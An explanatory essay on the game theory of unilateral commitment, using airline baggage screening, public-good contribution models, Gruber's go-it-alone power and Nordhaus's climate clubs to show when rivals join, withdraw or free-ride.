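# Committing First: When One Actor's Costly Commitment Brings Reluctant Rivals to Join, Withdraw or Free-Ride

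## The situation and the basic terms

A unilateral commitment binds one actor to a course of action whatever the others do. Governments have made such commitments on arms and emissions, firms on prices and safety, and, more recently, artificial intelligence companies on the pace of their own work. The actor that commits before its rivals choose is the first mover, and it often loses something by going first. It hopes that its rivals will find it better to join or drop out once they see that it will not turn back. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can help analyze whether they will.

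*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses the case of two airlines that transfer baggage to each other at a hub to examine whether firms have enough reason to invest in protection. It cites the destruction of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 by a bomb in a bag that another airline had accepted and then transferred. In the model, each airline decides whether to screen the bags that its own passengers check in. Screening costs 95 (the unit does not matter) and removes the risk from those bags, but not from bags transferred from the other airline. An airline that does not screen has a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in its own bags. If its partner does not screen, it also faces a 20 per cent chance of the same loss from a bomb in a transferred bag.

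Suppose airline A buys the machines, signs a long contract to run them, and makes sure that airline B knows. B has four broad responses. It can join by screening too. It can free-ride, which means enjoying the benefit of A's costly action without contributing its share. Fewer dangerous bags would then reach B, though B has paid nothing. It can withdraw, for example by ending the baggage exchange or leaving the hub. Or it can push back by lobbying against screening, threatening to take its transfer traffic elsewhere unless A drops the policy, or publicly binding itself never to screen.

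B chooses among these according to its payoffs, the numbers game theorists use to record how well each outcome serves an actor. B's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what A does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which each actor's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing course alone. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that equilibria matter because, if all the actors believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one of them would have reason to make it wrong by acting differently.

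A public good is a benefit that reaches people whether or not they helped pay for it. National defence is the standard example. In W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, which uses it, each citizen would rather the others paid, and only compulsory taxes solve the problem. Baggage screening is partly a public good. If only A screens, its machines lower A's expected loss by 80 and B's by 180, so most of the benefit goes to B, which did not buy them.

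### Three games

Small changes in cost or technology turn the airlines' problem into different games, and moving first has a different effect in each. At a price of 95, the airlines are in a stag hunt, named after hunters who can bring down a stag only by working together. Each cell gives A's expected cost and then B's, so lower numbers are better.

| Stag hunt (screening costs 95) | B screens | B does not |
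|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | 95, 95 | 295, 100 |
| **A does not** | 100, 295 | 280, 280 |

If B screens, A's cost is 95 if it screens too and 100 if it doesn't, so A does better to screen. If B doesn't screen, A's cost is 295 if it screens and 280 if it doesn't, so A does better not to. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both airlines screen and one in which neither does, and each airline's cost is 185 higher in the second.

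Kunreuther and Heal show that this happens only when the cost of screening falls within a certain range. Here *p* is the chance of a bomb in an airline's own bags, *q* is the chance of one arriving from a partner that does not screen, and *L* is the loss. When the partner screens, an airline's own screening saves it *pL*, or 100. When the partner does not, screening saves only *pL*(1 − *q*), or 80, because a bomb in a transferred bag can still cause the full loss. If screening costs less than 80, both airlines screen regardless, and if it costs more than 100, neither does.

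Inside the band, doubt can keep the airlines in the bad equilibrium because, on the same figures, each will screen only if it thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to do so. Cooperating unnoticed does not help. In Myerson's example of an island whose people have all settled on the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt, one islander who acts as if he lived among cooperators only cuts his own payoff from 20 to 0. But a visible first move reassures the other airline. Once B knows that A's machines are running and will keep running, B is choosing between 95 and 100, and it joins.

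Raise the price to 120 and the same formulas produce a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma (screening costs 120) | B screens | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | 120, 120 | 320, 100 |
| **A does not** | 100, 320 | 280, 280 |

Whatever B does, A saves money by not screening, and the same is true for B. Neither screens, so each pays 280, though each would have paid only 120 had both screened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) ranks the four payoffs from best to worst as temptation, reward, punishment and sucker. An airline that commits to screening here accepts the sucker's payoff. Its cost rises from 280 to 320, while its rival's falls from 280 to 100. The rival has no reason in this table to screen too, since doing so would raise its cost from 100 to 120.

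The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a version of the game in which either player may opt out for a payoff between punishment and reward. Opting out protects B against a partner who defects, but it is a poor choice against one who has bound itself to cooperate, because exploiting that partner still gives B the highest payoff. So a first move meant to drive a rival out has to change what the rival gets by staying.

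An enforceable contract between the two airlines would end the dilemma, but Humphreys (2008) argues in *Coalitions* that adding contracts to a prisoner's dilemma creates a different game and does not solve the original. His simplest contract is a conditional commitment that binds each player only if both sign, so one actor cannot make it binding alone.

Chicken needs a different technology. Imagine that one scanner at the hub could clear both airlines' bags, that it costs 150, and that the airlines split the bill if both agree to pay. (The model of Kunreuther and Heal never produces this pattern when the airlines are identical, because there each must protect its own bags.)

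| Chicken (one scanner serves both) | B pays | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 75, 75 | 150, 0 |
| **A does not** | 0, 150 | 280, 280 |

Each airline would buy the scanner rather than go without, but would much prefer that the other bought it. In both equilibria, one airline pays the full cost and the other pays nothing. If A can bind itself not to pay, B must choose between 150 and 280, so B buys the scanner. Myerson describes a similar game in which two people stand near an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if they fight over it. If one person expects the other to claim the asset, the other gets it.

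In chicken, moving first forces the rival to yield only if the first mover has committed to holding out. An airline that commits first to *paying* has in effect swerved, so its rival can drive on without paying. Taking a costly precaution first therefore leads rivals to join in a stag hunt, but lets them avoid taking it themselves in the other two games. Economists call actions strategic complements when more by one actor makes the others want to do more, and strategic substitutes when it makes them want to do less.

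### What makes a step a commitment

In the standard account of commitment, *An Essay on Bargaining*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that a bargainer may gain power over an opponent by giving up power over himself. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000, which the seller knows, but would like to pay $16,000. Asking for that price achieves nothing. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in all. The seller can see this, and has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

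The bet works because the seller knows about it, the buyer cannot easily escape it, and it is in place before the seller decides. If the seller never hears of it, the buyer gives up his flexibility and gains nothing. If the seller has meanwhile committed himself to $19,000, the two commitments are incompatible and there is no sale.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) generalized the idea. A commitment is one kind of "strategic move", an act that influences another person's choice by changing what that person expects the actor to do. Being able to make one is equivalent to having the first move. It does not guarantee success, because the other side still has to choose. In the earlier essay, Schelling had borrowed a phrase from accident law, saying that the party that commits leaves the "last clear chance" to the other. For example, a driver who is visibly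 going too fast to stop at a crossing leaves everyone else there with the last chance to avoid a collision.

Threats, warnings and promises resemble commitments but are not the same. In Schelling's usage, a commitment fixes what an actor will do, while a threat fixes how it will react to what another actor does. If A says it will refuse B's bags unless B screens, and refusing them would hurt A, that is a threat. B has no reason to believe it unless A is committed to carrying it out. If A would want to refuse the bags anyway, Schelling prefers to call the statement a warning. A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can enforce it or waive it. The buyer's bet is not a promise to the seller, because the seller cannot release him from it.

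Forecasts and announcements of intent are weaker still. An airline that forecasts it will be screening every bag by spring, or announces that it plans to, has not changed what it would gain by doing something else. However, Schelling allowed that a loud declaration can itself be a commitment if the speaker would suffer an intolerable loss of standing by going back on it and everyone who matters would notice.

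Schelling treats commitment as a penalty that an actor attaches to every course except the chosen one. He works through a small game in which only a penalty above 2 has any effect. If the penalty is smaller, the opponent can see that the actor would still do better by retreating, so the actor has only imposed a loss on itself.

The same calculation for the airlines gives a very different penalty in each game, assuming A could recover the price of screening by stopping. In the stag hunt, A would save 15 by stopping if B failed to follow, so a penalty slightly above 15 is enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty must exceed 40, and the commitment only locks A into the sucker's payoff. In chicken, A's refusal to pay for the scanner is believable only if the penalty for backing down exceeds 130.

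An actor that can revise its commitment at will faces almost no penalty for breaking it, so a rival will discount the commitment. In the stag hunt, B has to be more than 75 per cent sure that A will go on screening. A policy that A's managers can reverse at next month's meeting may not make B that sure, even if the managers are sincere. By contrast, another buyer in Schelling's essay is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. He may be no more determined than anyone else, but he cannot pay more.

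Formal contracts can also fail to bind. The seller in the first example might track down the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. Schelling also warns that vague terms weaken a threat, because both sides will want a way out when it is time to carry it out, and any loophole the threatened party can see makes the threat less credible in advance.

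### Early and first

An actor commits first if it commits before its rivals have chosen, and early if it commits before the relevant facts are known. People often confuse the two. The bargaining advantage that Schelling describes comes from committing first, while an actor that commits early gives up the chance to learn beforehand whether the commitment is worth making.

The airline example shows the size of the difference. Suppose A does not yet know whether screening will cost 95 or 120 and thinks the two equally likely, while B will decide only after the price is known. If A commits now, B will join at 95 and free-ride at 120, and A's average cost will be 207.5. If A waits for the price and still gets to move first, it will commit at 95 and hold back at 120, for an average of 187.5. Moving first after the price is known therefore saves A 92.5 compared with the 280 it pays when nobody screens,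 and committing before the price is known would reduce that saving by 20.

The best reason to commit early is that a rival may move first if the actor waits. If B binds itself against screening while A waits, A is stuck at 280 whatever the price turns out to be. On these figures, A should commit at once if it puts the chance of that above roughly 22 per cent, and wait if it puts the chance lower.

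The date on a document does not settle who was first either. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, each bound from the moment he signs. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, both are committed without having influenced each other, and there is no sale. The advantage may even go to the person who is known to be unable to receive mail, because the other cannot deter him from signing by sending a letter.

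## Whether rivals follow or free-ride

The two airlines could only screen or not screen. Most real commitments vary in size. A government can cut emissions by a little or a lot, and a firm can spend more or less on safety. A first mover then has to consider the slope of its rival's best response, which is how much the rival's best choice changes when the first mover does one more unit. The two efforts are called strategic substitutes if the slope is negative and strategic complements if it is positive.

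### Why rivals cut back

Suppose A and B both put effort into a public good. Each actor's benefit *b*(*G*) depends on total effort *G*, and its cost *c*(*g*) depends only on its own effort *g*. Each additional unit of total effort adds less benefit than the one before, as the tenth lifeguard on a beach adds less safety than the first. Each additional unit of an actor's own effort adds more cost than the one before.

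B adds effort until the marginal benefit (the value of one more unit of the total) equals B's marginal cost (the cost to B of supplying that unit), so that *b*′(*G*) = *c*′(*g*). If A then does a little more, the total rises and the marginal benefit falls below B's marginal cost, so B cuts its effort. The cut lowers B's marginal cost and brings the marginal benefit part of the way back up, and B stops cutting when the two are equal again.

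Differentiating the condition gives the size of the cut. For each extra unit of effort by A, B's effort changes by

*b*″ / (*c*″ − *b*″)

Here *b*″ is the negative rate at which the marginal benefit changes as the total grows, and *c*″ is the positive rate at which the marginal cost rises. The fraction therefore lies between −1 and 0, so B cancels only part of A's extra effort. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, derives the same slope for countries that share a pollutant. If one country cuts its emissions further, the others cut theirs by less than they otherwise would.

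For example, suppose each actor's net benefit is 12*G* − *G*² minus the square of its own effort. B's condition is then 12 − 2*G* = 2*g*, so its best response is 3 minus half of A's effort.

| | A's effort | B's effort | Total | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither commits** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 28 | 28 |
| **A commits to more** | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 27 | 29.52 |
| **A commits to less** | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 28.8 | 24.48 |
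| **Both do what is jointly best** | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 28.8 | 28.8 |

If A commits to 2.4, its half of the best joint plan, it ends up worse off than if it had never committed. A adds 0.4, but B cuts back by 0.2, so the total rises by only 0.2. The pair's combined payoff rises by 0.52, about a third of the 1.6 they could have gained by acting together, but B gains 1.52 while A loses 1.

A selfish first mover would instead commit to only 1.2 and leave B to do 2.4. This cuts the total to 3.6 and gives A the same 28.8 that it would get from full cooperation. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* restates the general result, which he first published in 1994, that when efforts add up, having one actor move first never raises the total above what simultaneous choice would produce.

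Varian's actors face a constant cost per unit of effort, which makes free-riding more extreme than in the table. The second mover adds only enough to bring the total up to the level it wants, so the first mover does best by doing either nothing or the whole job. It does nothing if it cares less about the result than its rival does. It also does nothing if it cares only slightly more, because the rival will then supply nearly as much as the first mover wanted. Varian concludes that anyone who wants the highest total should have the actor with less to gain per unit of cost go first, since the keener actor will then do the work.

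An actor that commits to more than is best for itself must therefore have some other motive or expect a different response from its rivals. In the 1991 model of unilateral emission cuts that Brandt builds on, the economist Michael Hoel simply assumes that one country gets extra satisfaction from its own cuts.

A commitment to hold back is also harder to make believable than a commitment to do extra. Once B has settled on 2.4, A would gain 0.72 by raising its effort from 1.2 to 1.8, so only a penalty above 0.72 would stop it. After committing to 2.4, A would gain only 0.18 by cutting its effort to its best response of 2.1. If A has already made the effort and can't take it back, it needs no penalty.

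People in laboratory experiments exploit the first move less than theory predicts. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* confirmed that contributing in turn lowers total contributions, but found no first-mover advantage. When Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) gave them a say in the timing, subjects tended to delay their contributions and avoided the harmful order, in which the person who values the good highly commits first to giving little.

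### What makes the cut large or small

At one extreme of the formula, marginal cost never rises, so *c*″ is zero and the slope is −1, as in Varian's model. B then cuts its effort by one unit for each unit A adds, until B is doing nothing.

If the marginal benefit never falls, *b*″ is zero and B does not respond. *A proposal for the reform of the Kyoto Protocol* (Karp and Zhao, 2006) makes this assumption for a short climate treaty. Damage depends on the stock of greenhouse gas, which a few years of cuts barely change, so each tonne cut is worth about the same however much other countries cut. Countries outside the treaty do not abate, whatever its members do. If the benefit in the worked example is 4*G* instead, each actor again does 2 without commitment. If A commits to 2.4, B stays at 2 and the total rises by the full 0.4. B still free-rides, gaining 1.6 while A loses 0.16.

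Cheap technology can make rivals reduce their own effort more when another actor commits first. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, model a group of countries that sets its emissions and abatement before the outsiders choose theirs. As abatement becomes cheaper, the outsiders respond more strongly to the group's choices. In the two-actor example, if the cost of effort were a quarter of its square, B would reduce its effort by 0.8 units for each unit A added, up from 0.5. Diamantoudi and colleagues find that this helps large coalitions hold together, but with abatement that cheap, countries would choose nearly the same emission cuts on their own, so the coalition adds little.

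The number of rivals also matters. If A had nine rivals like B, each would cut back only slightly when A did more, but together they would cancel nine tenths of A's increase. A first mover with many rivals may therefore achieve very little even if no single rival cuts back noticeably.

The same substitution can occur when firms build on one provider's AI model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that trains a language model and several competing firms that build on it. The provider and the firms can all pay for more safety training, and their contributions add up, although the firms' own data may suit their tasks better. The firms invest less in safety as the provider invests more, but the combined level does not fall. Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice and leaves out catastrophic risk.

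### When a first move draws others in

B will do more when A does more only if A's effort also makes B's next unit cheaper, or more valuable in some other way, by enough to outweigh the fall in B's marginal benefit.

B may follow if A's action lowers B's costs, either by solving engineering problems that B would otherwise have had to solve or by creating a market large enough to bring equipment prices down. In the worked example, each extra unit from A lowers B's marginal benefit by 2. If each unit A does beyond 2 also lowers B's marginal cost by 1, B still free-rides when A goes to 2.4, but it cuts back to 1.9 instead of 1.8. If each of those units lowers B's marginal cost by 3, B goes up to 2.1 and the total reaches 4.5. A's payoff is then 27.99, almost the same as before. A price drop caused by A's action makes B less inclined to cut back, whereas one that came before A acted makes B more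 inclined to do so, as Diamantoudi and colleagues found.

A threshold can make rivals join more abruptly. For example, a flood barrier might do nothing until the two actors have put in 4 units of effort between them, and then be worth 10 to each. Each actor's cost is still the square of its effort, so neither would build the barrier alone at a cost of 16.

If A commits to half a unit, B would have to supply 3.5 units at a cost of 12.25, so B does nothing and A's effort is wasted. If A commits to 1, B supplies the other 3 at a cost of 9 and comes out slightly ahead. If A commits to 2, B also supplies 2. The efforts are complements only until A commits enough to make finishing the job worthwhile for B, which here is about 0.84 units. Beyond that, each extra unit from A reduces B's contribution by one unit.

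When there are network effects or shared standards, actors gain by doing what others do. Suppose ten firms are deciding whether to adopt a common format for reporting accidents. Adopting costs 5, and each adopter gains 2 from every other adopter, whose reports it can now read. If one firm commits, a second would pay 5 to gain 2, so nobody follows. If three commit, a fourth would gain 6, so it would join, and the rest would follow because each would gain even more. A lone first mover can therefore fail to bring in rivals who would have followed a larger group, even when actions are strategic complements.

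Treaty designers can also create complements. Karp and Zhao propose letting members of a climate treaty pay a fine instead of abating, and sharing the money equally among the members. A member that pays gets back a share of its own fine, and that share shrinks as membership grows. If the fine is 6 and transaction costs are negligible, paying costs a member a net 3 in a treaty of two countries and 5 in a treaty of six. A country that would spend 5 on abatement and gain a benefit of 1 loses 4 by abating, so it will pay the fine in the small treaty and abate in the large one. The design changes nothing for countries outside the treaty.

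### Sum, weakest link and best shot

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that efforts add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed this, and named two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the level that everybody gets, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it. Varian illustrates the three rules with the defence of a city. The city's safety may depend on the total work put into one wall (adding up), on the height of that wall's lowest point (weakest link), or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest (best shot).

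The worked example's payoffs can show what a first move does under the two new rules. With these payoffs, an actor whose effort alone set the level would choose an effort of 3 and get a payoff of 18.

Under the weakest-link rule, B gains nothing by doing more than A, but it will match A up to 3. Any pair of equal efforts between 0 and 3 is therefore an equilibrium. If both are stuck at 1, each gets only 10. If A then commits to 3, B will match it and each will get 18. This is a stag hunt in which players choose how much effort to make. A's selfish best choice is also best for the pair, and Varian shows that when players move in turn, they always reach the best equilibrium.

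A's commitment can raise B's only up to a point, though. If B valued the benefit half as much, it would stop at 2 however far A went, and A would waste everything it did beyond 2. Varian finds that the actor with the least to gain per unit of cost determines the reliability of the whole system. Adding actors with differing costs makes the system less reliable, because it raises the chance that one of them will have little reason to try.

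Under the best-shot rule, one actor does 3 units of work and gets 18, while the other does nothing and gets 27. As with the airlines' shared scanner, a selfish first mover commits to doing nothing, and a first mover that commits to 3 leaves its rival with no work to do.

Hirshleifer concludes that a public good is less undersupplied under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and more undersupplied under the best-shot rule. He also uses the weakest-link rule to explain why people seem to behave unselfishly in disasters. He argues that people no longer gain by shirking when their community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the three rules on subjects who moved in turn. The results strongly confirmed their prediction that subjects would free-ride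 least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

Few real problems fit one rule exactly. Cornes (2007) examined "weaker-link" goods, for which low contributions count for more than high ones but don't settle the outcome alone. These goods have a single equilibrium, whereas pure weakest-link goods have many. A first mover therefore can't bring a rival to a better equilibrium just by reassuring it, and has to change what the rival stands to gain.

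### Does an example always help a little?

Supporters of unilateral action can argue that setting a good example must do at least some good, even if rivals take advantage of it. This is true in the worked example, where the total rises from 4 to 4.2. The total would rise by some amount whenever efforts add up, the marginal benefit falls and the marginal cost rises.

The claim can fail without those conditions. If each extra unit of effort is as burdensome as the last, total effort does not rise while the rival still has effort to withdraw. A first move achieves nothing if it falls short of a threshold, and effort beyond the rival's ceiling is wasted under the weakest-link rule.

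Under the best-shot rule, setting an example can do harm. Suppose B would do 3 if A did nothing, but A commits to 2 to set an example. B can still do 3 and get 18, but if it does nothing it gets 20 from A's effort alone. B therefore does nothing, and the level falls from 3 to 2. Private information can have a similar effect even without the best-shot rule. Barbieri and Malueg show that when each contributor has private information, crowding-out (the fall in some voluntary contributions that follows a rise in others) can be less than, equal to or more than one for one. When it is more than one for one, extra effort from one source lowers the total.

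When the effort is restraint in a race, rivals may again respond either way. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a small act of restraint by one AI company makes its rivals slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the commercial prize relative to each company's other stake.

Even where the claim holds, raising the total "a little" may not be worth the sacrifice. In the worked example, A gave up 1 to raise the total by 0.2, and might have put that 1 to better use.

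### Telling the cases apart

Comparing what rivals did before and after the first mover acted can mislead, because both sides may have reacted to the same accident or fall in prices. The rival may also have learned something from the first move. Brandt shows that when countries' costs are correlated and one country has privately learned that they are low, its unilateral cut can reveal this to the others and lead them to cut more.

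In the worked example, suppose A's commitment to 2.4 reveals to B that effort costs only half what B had thought. B will raise its own effort from 2 to 2.4. The efforts are still substitutes, although an observer could easily conclude from this rise that they are complements. Now that B knows the lower cost, it would cut its effort by two thirds of a unit for every further unit from A, so its free-riding would become visible if A made a second, larger commitment.

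Better evidence comes from changes that affect the first mover for reasons unrelated to its rivals. A court order that binds one firm alone, or a budget crisis in one country, changes that actor's effort but gives the others little information about their own costs. If A later gives up its policy and B does more, their efforts were substitutes; if B gives up too, they were probably complements. A rival that ignores several small steps and then responds all at once to a larger one probably faces a threshold.

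Where no such history exists, the best guide to whether rivals will follow is how the outcome depends on each actor's contribution. If the whole effort would collapse when the least careful actor did nothing, the weakest-link rule applies and a first mover has some hope of bringing others along. Rivals have little reason to follow if that actor's inaction would hardly change the result because somebody else has already done the job.

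Hirshleifer's three rules all describe public goods, so calling something a public good is not enough to predict whether rivals will follow or free-ride. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect free-riding to make companies and countries underinvest in AI safety. They say a few great powers might supply much of it out of self-interest, but warn that uncoordinated decisions by those powers could still provoke more racing.

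Whether rivals follow or free-ride probably depends on the part of AI safety involved. A published testing method is close to a best-shot good, because once one laboratory has found it, the others need not look for it. Security against theft is closer to a weakest-link good if a dangerous model stolen from any one laboratory would harm them all. If a company moves first on both, its rivals may have reason to use its published methods instead of developing their own, but to match its stronger security.

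## How a first mover can make staying out worse than joining

When screening costs 120, an airline that screens alone pays 320 while its rival pays 100, because the rival can keep handing over unscreened bags. Suppose airline A screens its bags and also refuses all bags from any airline that doesn't screen. Airline B can then either screen, at a cost of 120, or give up the baggage exchange and bear a cost of 100 plus the value of the exchange to it. B will screen if the exchange is worth more than 20 to it.

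Before the refusal, B could also stay in the exchange without paying, which was cheaper than joining or leaving. A commitment forces a rival to choose between joining and leaving only if it removes that option. If A had only committed more firmly to running its machines, B would have been more certain that it could keep free-riding.

The refusal also removes the risk A faced from B's bags, so A's cost falls from 320 to 120 plus whatever it loses by ending the exchange. If that loss is under 160, A does better than when neither airline screened and each had a cost of 280, so it doesn't need B to join.

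### Go-it-alone power

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber, in *Ruling the World* (2000), calls this kind of advantage "go-it-alone power". He argues that a state may join an arrangement voluntarily and still end up worse off than it was before the arrangement existed. This contradicts the belief that cooperation between states must benefit every state that takes part, which Cafruny (2001), in a review, traces to both of the dominant theories of international relations.

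His argument comes down to three inequalities, where *F* is the payoff to the first movers and *R* the payoff to the rival:

*F*(alone) > *F*(status quo)

*R*(join) > *R*(left out)

*R*(status quo) > *R*(join)

The first movers gain even if they proceed alone. The rival would rather join than be left out, but it preferred the old status quo to either outcome.

Suppose the rival gets 5 under the status quo, 3 if it joins and 1 if it is left out. It would veto the joint policy if it could, since 3 is less than 5, but the first movers gain even without the rival, so it can't stop them. Once they have gone ahead, the rival can no longer get 5, so it joins to get 3 instead of 1. It is then a reluctant partner, meaning one that joined only because staying out had become worse than joining, and that would have preferred no joint policy.

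If these numbers change slightly, the rival no longer has to join. If being left out is worth 4, it stays out. If outsiders get the policy's benefits without contributing, being left out may be worth 7, and the rival is glad that the others went ahead. And if the first movers would lose by proceeding alone, the rival can refuse to join and wait for them to give up, which returns its payoff to 5.

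Gruber's first movers want to proceed whatever the others do, so their announcement is a warning in Schelling's sense and is believable without a penalty. An actor that takes on a costly precaution in the hope that others will join would usually lose by going alone. In that case, it has to bind itself or find a way to gain while its rival stays out.

Gruber tested his theory on European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). A free-trade agreement between the United States and Canada took effect in 1989, and Mexican exporters then had to compete with Canadian firms with better access to the American market. Gruber argues that Mexico's leaders would have preferred no such agreement, but wanted to join once one existed. He makes a similar argument about the European Monetary System, which France and Germany launched in 1979 to limit swings between their currencies.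 Italy joined at the start and Britain entered the system's exchange-rate mechanism in 1990, although Gruber thinks both would have preferred to keep the earlier, looser arrangements.

A simpler explanation is that these countries joined because they expected to gain. Mexico's government was opening its economy anyway, asked for the talks, and wanted a treaty that would reassure investors and make its reforms hard for a successor to undo. Many Italian officials hoped that a link to the German mark would bring down inflation. Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credited Gruber with new insights into why states join international institutions, but disagreed with his explanation for the growing number and strength of those institutions.

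A rival's decision to join doesn't show whether it gains from the policy. Suppose that, once the first movers have acted, two rivals would each get 3 from joining and 1 from staying out. Both join, but if one had 5 before the first movers acted and the other had 2, only the second gains. A rival's preferences before the first movers acted are better evidence, though in Mexico's case they are ambiguous. Mexico rejected the idea of a North American free-trade area around 1980, which is consistent with Gruber's argument. But between then and 1990 it went through a debt crisis and a change of economic doctrine, so its leaders may have changed their minds about free trade.

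### What a first mover can use

To stop a rival from free-riding, a first mover needs control over something the rival wants. It can deny access to its market, as a port does when it turns away ships that fail a safety rule. It can admit the rival's goods but charge for them at the border, so that the rival pays whether it joins or not. It can impose sanctions on trade unrelated to the shared problem. Or it can reserve some benefit for members, such as technology, subsidies or recognition of their safety certificates.

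In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus distinguishes between external penalties, which bring in payoffs from another relationship, and internal penalties, which use only the moves already in the game. Members of a whaling treaty impose an external penalty if they tax the exports of a country that breaks it, and an internal one if they respond by hunting more whales themselves, which harms the whales they were trying to protect. Internal penalties become less effective as the group grows, because a large group has to undo a great deal of its own work to punish one small offender.

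An external penalty need not be large to make a rival join. In the earlier example of two actors whose efforts add up, B gains 0.72 by supplying 1.8 instead of matching A's 2.4. B will therefore join if it faces a fixed penalty of more than 0.72 for supplying less than 2.4. Each actor then gets 28.8, up from 28 when neither had committed. B joined under pressure and gave up the gain from free-riding, but it is still better off than it was at the start, so it is not a reluctant partner in Gruber's sense.

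A charge this small does not give A go-it-alone power. If B refused to join and paid the charge, A would get 27 plus the charge, which exceeds 28 only if the charge is above 1. With a charge between 0.72 and 1, A gains if B joins and loses if B does not, so A is relying on B to recognize that joining is in B's interest.

The effect also depends on whether the charge is fixed or grows with the shortfall. Suppose A charges B 1.2 for each unit by which its effort falls short of 2.4. B would still pay 0.72 if it stayed at 1.8, but it can now reduce the charge by raising its effort partway, so it moves to 2.1 and pays 0.36. A would have to double the rate to bring B all the way to 2.4. Under a fixed charge, a partial increase saves B nothing, so its only options worth considering are to stay at 1.8 and pay the charge or to rise to 2.4 and avoid it.

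Trade bans, by contrast, also hurt the countries that impose them. In a 1997 model by the economist Scott Barrett, countries that sign an environmental agreement can stop trading with those that don't. When only a few countries have signed, a ban would cut them off from most of the world, so outsiders don't believe they would carry it out. When nearly all have signed, each signatory loses little by banning trade with the last outsider, while the outsider loses almost all its trading partners. A treaty of this kind therefore needs a minimum membership before it takes effect. If enough countries sign, the rest join and nobody has to carry out the ban.

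Barrett had in mind the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. It barred members from importing those chemicals from non-members, and later restrictions covered exports and products such as refrigerators. It came into force only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, ratified it. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified it.

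It is hard to say how much of this the trade bans achieved, because from 1990 a special fund also paid the extra costs of poorer members, and substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be cheaper than many people had feared. A government that joined in the early 1990s might have done so for the money, for access to the market or to protect the ozone layer. Drawing on Barrett's 2003 survey of treaties, Nordhaus reports that very few treaties on global public goods induced countries to do much more than they would have done on their own, and that those that did included external penalties. This supports the argument for penalties, but there are too few successes to show that penalties alone are enough.

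### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposed that countries willing to put a price on carbon should form a club. Each member would keep its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, and all members would charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He used a model of 15 regions to calculate which would join at four target prices per tonne of carbon dioxide and at tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent.

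With no tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices. The table gives the cut in emissions if every region joins and the tariff the club needs to realise the potential gains from cooperation.

| Target price | Cut in emissions if all join | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% secures all the gains |
| $25 | 18% | 3% secures all the gains |
| $50 | 36% | 5% secures nearly all the gains |
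| $100 | 72% | Little gain below the highest tariffs, and some regions stay out even at 10% |

At a target of $25, a 1 per cent tariff brought in nine of the 15 regions. At $50, a 6 per cent tariff brought in 13. At $100, cutting emissions was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and each region that stayed out weakened the penalty on the others by leaving fewer members to levy it. With mid-range tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower under a $100 target than under a $50 one. A first mover can therefore get less from its rivals if it sets the target too high.

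Nordhaus works through the choice facing the United States when the other high-income countries are already members and the target is $25. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4 per cent tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. The tariff therefore shifts the balance in favour of joining by more than $50 billion a year. But most of that shift comes from the $36.7 billion the United States gains from tariffs on the countries still outside, which would disappear if everybody joined.

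Tariffs on outsiders might also let a single country start the club. Nordhaus estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year from being the only member and charging everyone else a 2 per cent tariff. If he is right, a large economy has go-it-alone power even though climate protection is a public good. His estimate depends on the assumption that the countries facing the tariff do not retaliate, and he proposes rewriting international trade law to forbid retaliation.

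Most countries in Nordhaus's model do better in a working club than in a world without one, so they would not be reluctant partners, although without a tariff they refuse to join because they prefer a free ride. In 12 per cent of the cases, however, a country ends up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Many of these losses fall on South Africa and a group of countries that Nordhaus calls Eurasia, because their economies emit a lot of carbon for what they produce. They must pay heavily either to cut emissions or in tariffs, and when they join, they do so for Gruber's reasons.

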